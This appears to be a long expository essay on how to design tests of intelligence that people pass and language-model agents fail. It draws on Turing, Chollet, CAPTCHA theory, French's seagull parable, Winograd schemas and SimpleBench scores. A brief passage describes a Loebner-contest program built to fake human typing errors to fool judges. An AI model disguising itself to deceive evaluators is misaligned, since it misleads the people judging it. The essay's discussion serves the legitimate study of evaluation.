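# Tests of intelligence that people pass and language-model agents fail

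## What would such a test have to show?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools or an environment so that it can act over many steps. Someone who asks a plain chatbot for a train ticket gets instructions for buying one. An agent built on the same model can open the railway's website, fill in the form, detect that the payment has failed and try again. Such agents write software, search the web and operate desktop programs, and people disagree about whether any of this amounts to intelligence.

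People who doubt that language-model agents are intelligent are often challenged to name a test that most people pass and the agents reliably fail. *intelligence is jagged*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, likens this to the "name the trait" argument in ethics, in which someone who defends our treatment of animals has to name the trait that justifies it, and the opponent then looks for an animal that has the trait. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI systems, offers a related standard in an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. One of its working definitions is that artificial general intelligence exists once nobody can find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. On that definition, one sound test that humans pass and AI fails is enough to show that general intelligence has not arrived.

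### Model, harness and agent

A test of an agent always tests a model together with its harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model decides on its next step, uses a tool to carry it out, and reads the result before continuing. The harness is the software around this cycle that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools and determines how the agent proceeds after a failed step. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines a harness h as three procedures: one selects what the model sees at each step, one carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task, and one decides when the episode ends. An agent is the pair (m, h) of a model m and a harness h. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it, according to product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).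 Some writers prefer the word "scaffold", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds recurring features in the literature but no agreed definition.

An agent can fail because of its model or its harness. An agent that gets lost in a maze may have a model that cannot plan a route, or a harness that deletes the first half of the map from the model's view. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and model working together. The choice of harness can also change a result a great deal. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a case in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised one model's score by 0.6 points under one harness and by 22.6 points under another. A claim that agents fail a test therefore needs to name the models and harnesses.

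### Why intelligence needs a proxy

Researchers cannot measure intelligence directly, so they have to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly either.

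One of the review's examples is GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. The property of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right number. The score is an imperfect proxy because a model can score well with little reasoning if it has seen the problems before, and can get no credit for correct reasoning if it prints the answer in the wrong format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require particular output formats, which can be hard for models to produce.

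Psychologists have not agreed on a definition of intelligence that would remove the difficulty. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews the main proposals, including Spearman's single general factor with specific competences beside it, Thurstone's seven primary abilities, and Sternberg's practical, creative and analytical intelligence. Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized abilities is especially useful here. Fluid ability is tested with novel problems, where earlier knowledge helps little, and crystallized ability with tasks such as vocabulary tests, where it helps a lot. A system trained on much of what people have written starts with a large advantage on tests of crystallized ability.

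*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the result and the capability were the same thing. This can mislead, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes, because models with strong scores on established reasoning benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. The paper considers whether the two kinds of task call on different abilities, but finds it more plausible that some of the older benchmarks lacked construct validity.

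### Turing's game and Chollet's definition

The best-known proxy is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with a version that has no machine. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. If the interrogator is wrong as often as before, the machine has done well. Turing offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Typed messages prevent physical differences from affecting the result. He saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

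Turing raised an objection to his own game and called it very strong. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and fail the game for that reason. Similarly, a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic. Turing replied that the objection doesn't matter if a machine plays the game well anyway. This reply doesn't address the objection when a machine fails, so it doesn't help someone who wants to draw a conclusion from the failure.

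Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator in his imitation game would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. In July 2023, Biever (2023) reported in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* that several researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-4 would probably pass the popular version of the test, by fooling many people in short conversations. The short form of the game is therefore a poor candidate for a test that people pass and language-model agents fail.

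Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, disliked the game for another reason: it leaves the definition of intelligence to human judges who have no clear definition. His main argument, though, was that skill alone doesn't demonstrate intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same of a program whose developers wrote the skill in or supplied millions of practice games. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a program as much skill as they want, and that skill hides how well the program copes with anything new.

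Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over the range, with a weight for how much each task matters. Priors are what the system knows at the start. Experience is the information it receives while it learns. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations in the final test differ a great deal from those in training. Of two learners that start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the quick one is the more intelligent on this measure.

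Nobody can precisely measure the denominator of this fraction for a language model. Chollet conceded that a full count of prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles along these lines. He also said that his definition was not the one true definition, and critics have agreed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a benchmark built on the definition risks measuring aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. Both criticisms seem fair, but neither undermines the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one. A two-sided test needs that distinction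 because agents already have so many skills.

### The two-sided requirement

Computer security supplied a formal version of "people pass, programs fail" years before language models. A CAPTCHA is the small test that a website sets to keep automated programs out, such as typing a distorted word. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, defined it with three numbers. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the human population succeeds on it with probability greater than β. The third number, η, is a ceiling for programs. Adapted to agents, the requirement reads as follows. A test is two-sided at the levels α, β and η if

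- at least a share α of a stated human population passes it with probability greater than β, and
- every agent (m, h) in a stated set passes it with probability at most η, where η lies far below β.

For example, if α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and η = 0.05, 80% of people would pass more than 90% of the time, and no agent in the set would pass more than 5% of the time.

The original definition is stricter about programs, requiring more than that current ones fail. Von Ahn and colleagues required that any program scoring better than η could be used to solve a hard AI problem, meaning one that no current program solves and that the AI community agrees is difficult to solve. They relied on agreement because they could not prove that no program can pass the test, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that does. They also noted that many in the field expected all such problems to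 be solved eventually. For the same reason, the results of a two-sided test need a date.

A modest gap between people and programs on a single item can be enough, because repetition widens it. For example, a person might pass a single item 90 per cent of the time and a program 30 per cent. If a test has ten new items and requires at least seven correct answers, the person passes about 98.7 per cent of the time and the program about 1.1 per cent, assuming the results are independent.

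A test can satisfy both inequalities without measuring intelligence. Distorted words separated people from the programs of 2003, but they also separate sighted people from blind people, and the paper notes that colour-blind people might do badly on some tests of this kind. Neither failure would be evidence about intelligence. Von Ahn and colleagues also ask readers not to inspect their definition of an AI problem "with a philosophical eye". A website only needs to tell people from programs, so it doesn't matter there that the test may not measure intelligence. Anyone who offers a two-sided test as evidence about intelligence has to defend separately the claim that it measures intelligence (its construct validity).

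The two purposes also call for different test designs. A CAPTCHA needs a program that produces endless items with their answers, and its designers refuse to rely on a secret stock of questions. Chollet advises against tasks for which anyone can generate new data, because a developer could use the generator to prepare a system for the test. A test therefore cannot fully provide both many fresh attempts and protection against such preparation.

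### What "reliably fail" demands

An agent that fails once may have been unlucky. If its true pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such failures, the upper 95 per cent bound on the pass rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 cases.

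| Failures in a row, no passes | Upper 95% bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An afternoon of informal testing of a chatbot yields roughly five or ten failed attempts, and an agent that passes a quarter of the time or more could still produce that result. Sixty failures with no passes lower the upper bound on the pass rate to about 5 per cent. An agent with a true pass rate of 5 per cent could still succeed by persistence, because it would pass at least once in sixty tries about 95 per cent of the time.

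Sixty attempts at one item, however, measure performance on that item only. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 programming tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks in every run, solved 10 in every run, and had mixed results on the other 35, so later runs on a task mostly repeated the first result. Results are less consistent in other set-ups. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark built on a scientific simulator, 59 per cent of the items could change between right and wrong across reruns of the same configuration, while the overall score moved by only a few points.

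Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the arithmetic for spending a fixed number of attempts. With n items and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between items and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same item. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. For 400 attempts, and items that differ five times as much as attempts do, 100 items with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 10 items with 40 attempts each.

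The same formula can roughly correct the rule of three. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between items, and Mustahsan and colleagues measured it at 0.63 for GPT-5 with web search on the hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for agents with tools. At that value, six items with ten attempts each carry about as much information as nine independent attempts. If every attempt fails, the upper bound on the pass rate is then near 28 per cent, instead of the 5 per cent that sixty independent attempts would give. A run of pure failures has no variance, so the tester cannot estimate the correlation from it and has to use a figure from other data. It is safer to give the agent sixty different items, drawn at random from the class in question, once each. The bound of 5 per cent then applies to the agent's average pass rate over the class. It does not apply under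 adversarial selection, where the tester chose the items because current models fail them.

Repeated attempts within one session need particular care because they may not be independent. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments from psychology, found that agents violate the assumption of independent trials more than human participants do. An agent working through a web browser has its past actions in its context and easily starts repeating them, so sixty trials in one session may reflect a single early decision.

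Agents can also score zero repeatedly for mundane reasons. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model never passes a task in many trials, the task is usually broken. In one audited benchmark for command-line work, a task required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the scoring program checked only one location. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) adds that a run can finish without a genuine attempt, for instance because the agent launched the wrong specialist model, and reports the number of genuine attempts separately from the scores on them. Mustahsan and colleagues counted every run that exceeded 120 seconds as a wrong answer. That suits a buyer who needs quick replies, but a test of what agents cannot do should report timeouts and crashes separately from wrong answers.

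### Conditions for a good proxy

A test that is to count as evidence about intelligence should meet five conditions.

1. Most people pass. The tester needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test, and has to say who was in the group. Only about a third of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with one. A baseline also helps to expose broken tasks, provided that people and agents receive the same instructions.

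2. Agents fail repeatedly. A reliable failure persists over fresh attempts, rewordings and reasonable changes of harness. School examinations seldom ask one question in several phrasings, but small changes of wording can alter a language model's answer. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a related point about design: to tell the effects of item, model and harness from plain randomness, a tester needs several models and harnesses on the same items, and repeated runs of each combination.

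3. Others can check the score. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight; what counts is whether the booking exists in the airline's database. Scoring rules can be wrong as well. Anthropic describes a model that found a loophole in an airline's policy and so reached a better result for the customer, which the benchmark marked as a failure. Turing's game is weak on this condition, since another interrogator might have reached another verdict.

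4. The failure does not come from a missing sense organ or tool. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is what it is able to do under suitable conditions. An agent that receives a maze as a blurred screenshot may perform badly and still be competent at mazes. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side requirements on their own, for example by checking whether a model can produce the required format before marking down its reasoning.

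5. Success would be hard without the ability in question. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, breaks this condition, and so does any shortcut. A practical check is to try to build a crude solver, such as a lookup table or an exhaustive search, that plainly lacks the ability. If the crude solver passes, a pass by an agent is weak evidence too.

The last two conditions are difficult to meet together. To rule out a missing tool as the cause of failure, the tester gives the agent more help, such as a cleaner image, a notebook, or a program that tracks where it has been. At some point, the help does part of the work the test is meant to measure. For example, a harness that draws a map of the maze makes up for poor memory, but it may also do most of the exploring.

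## What does testing whether an animal can fly teach about testing intelligence?

Testing whether an animal can fly is similar to testing for intelligence, but easier. People knew which animals could fly long before anyone understood how wings work, yet a careless test of flight can still give the wrong answer. Several writers on artificial intelligence have used the comparison, mostly to criticise tests that measure resemblance to humans.

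### The seagull test

The best-known version is a parable in French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). On a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flight. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying aloft, because clouds, smoke, kites and children's balloons do that. Having wings and feathers doesn't work either, because penguins have both.

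The philosophers give up on defining flight and adopt a test modelled on Turing's imitation game. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks a machine whose inventor claims it flies. The philosophers may run any experiment, but they may look only at the screens. The machine passes if they can never tell which is which.

This test correctly excludes bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs. It also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds, all of which fly. French suspected that only seagulls would pass, and perhaps only seagulls from that island. The islanders accept this because they treat a pass as proof of flight but conclude nothing from a failure.

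Like Turing's game, the seagull test doesn't help a doubter whose evidence is that a machine failed it. Practically every seagull passes and every aeroplane fails, so it meets the formal requirement for a two-sided test, with seagulls in the place of people. Even so, an aeroplane's failure doesn't show that it can't fly.

French drew the same conclusion about Turing's game, which he thought tests for intelligence as humans practise it. He also objected that the game gives only a yes-or-no result. Spiders have a little intelligence, sparrows have more, and dogs, monkeys, eight-year-old children and adults have still more. He thought a good test should at least roughly reflect such differences.

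### Subcognitive questions

French still had to show that an interrogator could expose an intelligent machine merely because it had not lived a human life. He proposed "subcognitive questions", which he had presented at a conference in *Subcognitive Probing* (1988). A question is subcognitive if the answer reveals something about the unconscious associations between concepts that a person builds up over a lifetime.

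One kind relies on a laboratory finding called associative priming. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The day before the game, the interrogator gives a word-recognition task to a group of people and records their average times. She then gives the same task to the two candidates and identifies the one whose times are closer to the averages as the human.

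French also offered questions that look like ordinary requests for an opinion, since a critic might complain that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. In some, people rate from 0 to 10 how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star. These words are in no dictionary, so people judge them by half-noticed echoes of words such as "ugly", "blob" and "cuddly". In other questions, people rate familiar things in unfamiliar roles, such as dry leaves as hiding places or pens as weapons. A definition of dry leaves doesn't mention that children hide in piles of them, but someone who grew up among trees will probably think of it.

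The interrogator puts fifty to a hundred such questions to her sample and again picks the candidate whose answers are closer to the average. French thought that this candidate would almost certainly be the human. His rule has a weakness that becomes visible in symbols. Let mᵢ be the group's average rating on question i and rᵢ the candidate's rating. French left the measure of closeness open, but a natural choice is

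D = the average of (rᵢ − mᵢ)² over all the questions

Individuals differ from the average, so over many questions the human candidate's D comes to about σ², the variance among people. The machine's D comes to about e², its mean squared error in matching the averages, so the interrogator will tend to mistake the machine for the human whenever e² is smaller than σ². If people typically differ from the average by two points and the machine by one, the human's D is about 4 and the machine's about 1, and the interrogator picks the machine as the human. The game therefore exposes only machines whose associations are further from the average than an ordinary person's. French assumed that a machine's always would be, unless it had experienced the world as people do.

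Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a disembodied computer can answer subcognitive questions. His program had never hidden in a pile of leaves, but it used a search engine to reach a large body of text and computed statistics from it. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) questions whether such a program counts as disembodied, because it depends entirely on that text. This is a fair point about the word "disembodied", but it doesn't make French's argument sound. French rightly thought it hopeless for programmers to enter associations one by one or collect them by polling, but he did not consider that people write down enough of their experience for a program to recover many of the associations from the text. Language models learn from far more text than Turney's program could use.

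Recent results with the imitation game also count against French, though less than they seem to. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that interrogators who questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. Their questions included small talk about the day, the weather and the view from the window. But French's claim in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) was about a rigorously administered test, and an interrogator who brings polled averages for a hundred strange questions is far more rigorous than one who asks about the weather. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, similarly distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing by experts, and adds that there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar tests.

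French also argued that banning subcognitive questions could not repair the game. He imagined a person identical to us except that their eyes are on their knees. Riding a bicycle, crawling and wearing long trousers would be different for this person, and the resulting associations would reveal the difference in a typed conversation, even though nobody thinks eye position is essential to intelligence. But questions about categories and analogies, which any test of intelligence should include, draw on the same associations.

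French seems to have been right that no question is entirely free of them, but some questions are worse than others. A puzzle about coloured squares on a grid depends much less on childhood experience than a question about hiding in leaves does, so a tester can reduce the problem. French believed that intelligence requires some network of overlapping associations, but that it need not be a human one.

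### Aeroplanes that don't look like birds

The history of aviation suggests that resemblance is a poor goal as well as a poor test. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes how early builders of flying machines attached beaks to them and tried to make the wings flap. As late as the turn of the twentieth century, the United States granted a patent for a flying suit covered in feathers. Hayes and Ford considered such imitation sensible at the time, since nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. The Wright brothers succeeded by solving lift, stability, steering and power-to-weight ratio as separate problems, using any means available, including box kites and a launch catapult. A standard AI textbook likewise observes that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

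Even so, imitating birds was a reasonable way to begin designing flying machines. Hayes and Ford count Otto Lilienthal's gliders among the pioneering experiments, and he based their wings and tails on the anatomy of birds. But resemblance to a bird would have been a bad test of whether a machine in the air was flying.

Hayes and Ford mainly objected to the experimental design of Turing's game. A machine passes if the judge finds no difference, but he may find none either because there is none or because he asked the wrong questions. The islanders face the same problem if they never think to check whether the object on the radar dips in flight. The game also rewards disguise. In the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, one program was programmed to sometimes mistype a word and then correct it at human typing speed. Some judges in the same competition mistook a woman for a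 machine because she wrote long, informative, well-constructed paragraphs.

### A flight test without a seagull

A better test of flight would specify what the subject has to do and ignore how it looks while doing it. In one such test, the subject starts on level ground in still air, with as long a run-up as it needs and no outside push. It has to rise at least two metres and stay above that height for thirty seconds. The table applies this test to eight subjects as a thought experiment, and the results are what we would expect from common knowledge of the animals.

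| Subject | Expected result | Comparison with ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | Passes | Agrees |
| Chicken | Flutters up and comes down within seconds, so it fails | Unclear, because people disagree about chickens |
| Penguin | Fails | Agrees, despite the wings and feathers |
| Ostrich | Fails | Agrees, despite the wings and feathers |
| Flying squirrel | Fails, because it can only glide downwards | Agrees, despite the name |
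| Bat | Passes if it can get off the ground, which some species do badly | May be wrong |
| Moulting duck | Fails until its flight feathers grow back | Right about this duck today, wrong about ducks |
| Aeroplane | Passes with fuel, a pilot and a runway | Agrees |

Testing whether something can fly classifies penguins, ostriches and aeroplanes more accurately than checking whether it looks like a flying bird. The test also requires no theory of how wings work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary sceptic, before powered flight, who points out that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing. That sceptic could still have tested a pigeon and correctly concluded that it can fly.

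The tester does need to know what can be mistaken for flight. A false positive is a subject that passes without being able to fly, and the usual causes are gliding and rising air. Physics shows how the conditions of the test exclude both. For a winged body at a steady speed through the air,

rate of climb = updraught + (power − drag × speed) ÷ weight

where the updraught is the speed at which the surrounding air is rising and power is what the muscles or engine contribute to the motion. A glider has no power, so in still air it always sinks. Suppose it sinks at one metre per second. If it starts from a cliff 60 metres high, it stays in the air for a minute and would pass any test that merely required thirty seconds aloft. In air that rises at one metre per second, it holds its height indefinitely. Starting on level ground removes the first advantage and still air removes the second, so the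 subject has to supply the power itself.

The one remaining false positive is a helium balloon of the right weight, which would rise and hover for thirty seconds without doing anything. The balloon's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it flies, so the tester can either exclude it by requiring that the subject be heavier than the air it displaces, or decide that balloons do fly, as people who travel in them often say.

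False negatives, where a subject can fly but fails the test, are more varied. A pigeon fails if it has a broken wing, if the cage has a low ceiling, or if it sees no reason to leave the ground. An aeroplane fails if the lawn is too small for it to take off. Many bats take off by dropping from a perch, so starting on level ground puts them at a disadvantage that has little to do with flying. The tester can let the bat start from a perch and require it to finish higher than it started, which a glider can't do in still air. The perch helps the bat without doing the work that the test is meant to measure, and a tester of agents should look for a harness that does the same for an agent.

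The duck shows the difference between performance and competence. It would fail every flight test this week, but only because it temporarily lacks feathers. The failure shows that this duck can't fly today, not that it can never fly or that no duck can. Claims about agents vary just as widely in scope, from one model with one harness to every agent that anyone could build from a language model.

The result also depends on the thresholds. If the test required only three seconds of flight and had a lower bar, a lively chicken might pass. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in December 1903 lasted about 12 seconds and would have failed, while their longest flight that day, at about 59 seconds, would have met the time requirement. Both took place in a strong headwind, which breaks the rule about still air, but that rule is stricter than necessary. A steady horizontal wind shortens the take-off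 run but doesn't hold the aeroplane up, so the tester only needs to exclude rising air. Reporting how long and how high the subject flew is better than reporting only whether it passed.

Similar corrections apply to tests of intelligence. A model's training is like the height of the cliff, which is why Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by prior knowledge and experience. A helpful harness can act like an updraught. But a model's training is harder for a tester to measure than the height of a cliff.

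### Tests that birds pass and aeroplanes fail

It is easy to devise a test that most birds pass and aeroplanes reliably fail. Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on the branch of a tree or scoop a swimming fish out of the sea. They also pointed out that aeroplanes fly at three times the speed of sound, miles above the clouds. The failures are real, and they have more to do with flying than a failure to lay eggs would, but they don't show that aeroplanes can't fly.

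*Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, an essay partly written by the language model GPT-3, satirises this kind of argument. It treats birds as the only known "general flight" machines and aeroplanes as narrow devices that do well on artificial benchmarks for speed and altitude. No aeroplane can catch a goat and throw it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or push a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can soon after hatching. The essay dismisses the objection that these tasks have nothing to do with flight, arguing that only performance at the tasks of real birds matters. It concludes that pigeons' jobs carrying messages are safe, and that pigeons could later retrain to supervise aeroplanes.

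The satire is effective against the argument that machines have no intelligence because humans can still do some things better. A machine can be very good at the central part of an ability and still lack many related skills that people or animals have. It can also change the world while lacking those skills, as aeroplanes did even though they cannot perch.

The satire is less effective against a doubter who chooses the test carefully. The joke depends on readers already knowing that throwing goats is not part of flying. They have no such shared knowledge about whether intelligence includes abilities like learning the rules of an unfamiliar game or remembering last week's mistake. A doubter may reasonably hold that these are as central to intelligence as staying up is to flight. The satire also confuses whether aeroplanes can fly with whether they can replace birds at particular jobs, such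 as throwing goats off cliffs, for which an eagle is the better choice.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Flight has an agreed physical criterion. If two people argue about whether a flying squirrel flies, they can measure whether it gains or loses height in still air, which leaves only the choice of words to dispute. But they may agree on every score a language model has ever received and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

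Physicists have a theory of flight and psychologists lack one of intelligence, but people also agree more about what flies than about what is intelligent. French's two island philosophers had no theory of flight, yet both knew that the pebble wasn't flying and that the seagull was, so they could reject one definition after another. A tester can use such clear cases to check a test before applying it to doubtful cases. With intelligence, people agree about a stone and about an adult human, but they disagree about language-model agents, which are the cases the test is supposed to decide. French concluded that philosophers of AI may need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it. He expected the theory to involve abilities such as categorising, making analogies and learning new concepts.

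Perhaps agreement will come from a change in language. Rapaport notes that a word for one kind of thing can come to cover several kinds, as "fly" and "computer" did. In 1936 Turing used "computer" only for people who computed; by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. "Think" may be widening in the same way. Rapaport argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. That may be true of how society treats these systems, but it doesn't help to choose a test. People could measure whether an aeroplane stayed up without waiting for the word "fly" to widen. They could also begin to call agents intelligent without finding out whether an agent can cope with a situation it has never met.

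A single success also proves more in a test of flight than in a test of intelligence. An animal that rises from the ground in still air and stays up for thirty seconds has flown, whatever mechanism it used, because the tester only has to rule out help from height and wind. When an agent solves a puzzle, it is always possible that it saw the answer in training (contamination), so the tester also has to ask where the answer came from.

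One field and a stopwatch are nearly enough to test whether an animal can fly, but if intelligence is several abilities, a single task can't test them all, however well the tester controls the conditions. Descartes made a related argument in the seventeenth century, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. He held that reason is a universal instrument that works in all kinds of situations, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought a machine might therefore do well at some tasks, but could not in practice have enough different parts to act as we do in every circumstance of life. A test built on this idea would need many different tasks, including some that the machine's builders had not foreseen.

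## Do everyday-reasoning puzzles still catch language models out?

A short written question that needs no expertise seems like the simplest two-sided test to make. Anyone can write one, and nobody can blame a model's failure on its lack of eyes or hands, since answering takes only reading and writing, which language models can do. Most of the tests below give the model a short prompt and no tools, so they evaluate models more than agents.

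A wrong answer can have several causes, which don't count equally against a model's intelligence. One is tokenisation. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, which can hide the letters of a word or split a long number awkwardly, so the failure resembles poor eyesight. Another is a memorised template, where the model gives the usual answer to a familiar kind of problem although a detail has changed. A model may also treat an odd detail as a slip and answer the question that the user probably meant. Finally, it may lack a working idea of who and what is where and how one thing affects another, which would be a failure of understanding.

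### Winograd schemas

In his 1972 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Readers make the switch without effort, apparently because they know why a council might refuse a permit.

Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to test understanding with pairs of sentences he called Winograd schemas. In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, or because it is too small, and the program has to identify which object "it" refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell the test's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them helped to create the test, and Kocijan, as a graduate student, built the first program that did much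 better than chance on it.

The single changed word was meant to defeat statistical shortcuts, such as always choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, a program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both and is right about exactly one. The testers used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program would average 50 per cent.

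Levesque's rules also excluded pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" requires no knowledge of medicine, because pills can't be pregnant. The rules excluded a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because it is going so fast, too, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

People score about 95 per cent on Winograd schemas, while the programs of 2011 scored little better than 50. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs got 58 per cent on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. In May 2019 Kocijan's program reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group's program had reached 90.1 per cent. Both programs used large language models with additional training on similar sentences.

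Some of the success came from flaws in the test. Kocijan and colleagues cite a finding that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and "it" has to be repaired. A model can pick the roof simply because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. According to a later analysis, lenient scoring and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data also contributed, and scores dropped significantly after corrections for these problems.

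The design also had a more basic weakness. The changed word blocks shortcuts that ignore it, but not shortcuts that use it, and a program trained on an enormous amount of text has many of those. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The lack of a model of the situation is a good explanation for why the early programs failed, but the success of later programs doesn't show that they had one.

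### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of multiple-choice questions by Philip of the channel AI Explained. They cover space and time, social behaviour, and wording designed to mislead. In an invented example of the style, Anna pours 300 millilitres of water into a glass, drinks 50, turns the glass upside down to read the maker's name on its base, and puts it back on the shelf. How much water is in the glass? The answer is none, because the water spilled when she turned the glass over, though subtraction alone would give 250 millilitres.

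Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes *SimpleBench* as a set of 213 questions with six options each, so guessing scores about 17 per cent. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The prompt tells the model to pick the most realistic answer, which makes it harder to excuse a wrong answer by saying the model read an odd question charitably.

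An early version of SimpleBench's website said that English-speaking people could score over 90 per cent, while the leading models scored less than 50. The measured human baseline in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* is lower, at 83.7 per cent, and comes from nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a company that makes a web browser, adds that these nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that each answered 25 random questions.

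That makes 225 human answers, or about one per question. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about five points, so the baseline could lie between 79 and 89 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because nine people may differ from the population in ways that asking them more questions wouldn't correct.

Models scored far below this at first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 27 per cent in 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent. In later copies of the SimpleBench leaderboard, the top score was 76.4 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and then 81.9 per cent, by Claude Fable. The latest scores come from Tabbit, which copied the leaderboard on 8 September 2026 but could not recheck the figures against the original. Tabbit lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6. If these figures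 are right, the best models are level with the nine people, since a lead of three points is well within the margin of error.

The project originally kept all its questions private to prevent contamination, but has since published a file of public ones. Privacy makes the rise in scores more credible, but the early failures are hard to explain because outsiders can't check how often a model followed a memorised template and how often it lost track of the situation. Tokenisation is unlikely to be a major cause, because the questions are about everyday events.

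### Familiar problems with altered details

A perturbation test alters a problem that was probably in models' training data, so that the memorised answer is wrong. In the riddle of the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, the farmer needs seven river crossings. If he has only a goat and the boat has room for both, he needs one. A model that still answers seven is giving the memorised answer instead of solving the altered problem.

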